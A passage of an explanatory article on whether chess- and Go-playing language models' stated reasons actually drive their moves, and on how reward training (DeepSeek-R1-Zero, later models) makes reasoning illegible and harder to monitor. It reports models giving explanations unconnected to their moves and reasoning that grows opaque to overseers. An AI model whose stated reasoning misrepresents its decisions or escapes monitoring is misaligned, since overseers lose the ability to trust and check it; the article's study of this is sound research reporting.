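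Parfenova also found that irrelevant explanations can make a model rank moves less accurately. Given only the position, another model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked the correct move among its top three in about 40 per cent of puzzles. When she added an explanation of a different puzzle, that share fell to 26 per cent with brief explanations and 22 per cent with calculations. But in this experiment one model read what another had written, and Parfenova points out that it doesn't show how GPT-4.1-mini made its own decisions.

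Checking whether a model's stated reasons are true does not show whether they led to its move. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that checks individual claims in a chess model's reasoning. A model could pass such a check by listing true facts that had no effect on its move. It could also fail while accurately reporting why it chose the move, if the choice resulted from mistakenly treating an empty square as occupied by a bishop.

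Sometimes a mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its move is visible without an experiment. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) includes an answer in which a model discusses moving its king and activating its rooks, then plays b2 to b3, a move it never mentioned.

### Reasons given after the game

People who comment on a finished game also explain its moves after they were played, usually knowing who won. Readers don't mind, because a commentator doesn't claim to have caused the moves. If she says a move prepared an attack on the left, readers can judge from the board whether it did.

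LoGos learned from comments of this kind, but its text presents the reasons as thoughts that occur while it chooses a move, and the frowns and the fan add to that impression. Until an experiment shows that the reasons affect the moves, it is safer to read the text as commentary and check the variations with an engine.

Parfenova compared the models' explanations with a few recordings of people. In two public commentaries, nearly every passage contained words such as "here" or "behind", and 61 per cent used a chess concept. The models used far fewer of both and many more coordinates. But the people were discussing different positions from the models and could see a board. Their style also doesn't prove that their reasons were more faithful.

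### Reasoning learned from rewards

The nearest parallel to AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an existing language model on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers and the right format but giving it no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it learned to write longer solutions and check its own steps.

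Its reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team began with thousands of readable worked examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, to make the reasoning easier for people to read. They reported that this reward slightly lowered performance.

Later work suggests the problem is common but not inevitable. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 models and found that reward training often made their reasoning hard to follow, especially on difficult questions, although their final answers remained clear. When a model had to rely only on the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half. Yet when a model answered the same question several times, its less readable attempts were no more successful than the others. The unreadable passages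 may therefore help the model reach its answers without being better than plain language. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Reward training doesn't always have this effect in games. LoGos still wrote fluent Chinese after reward training, although its rewards didn't depend on readability beyond the required format. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that reward training stopped a chess model from claiming checkmates that didn't exist and reduced its illegal moves, but didn't improve its choice of moves.

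In its last stage of training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from results instead of imitating human solutions, as AlphaGo Zero had, and it too seems to have become stronger but harder to understand. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including mathematics, arguments and stories, while AlphaGo Zero started from random numbers. Even the least readable reasoning DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced was made of words and symbols that people had invented.

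Self-play also produces a winner even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn something from its first games. A language model that started from random numbers would almost never earn a reward for solving a mathematics problem. Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this difficulty when they gave general language models reward training in Go without first teaching them from KataGo's analyses and human comments. None of the models reached the level of the network that imitates beginners.
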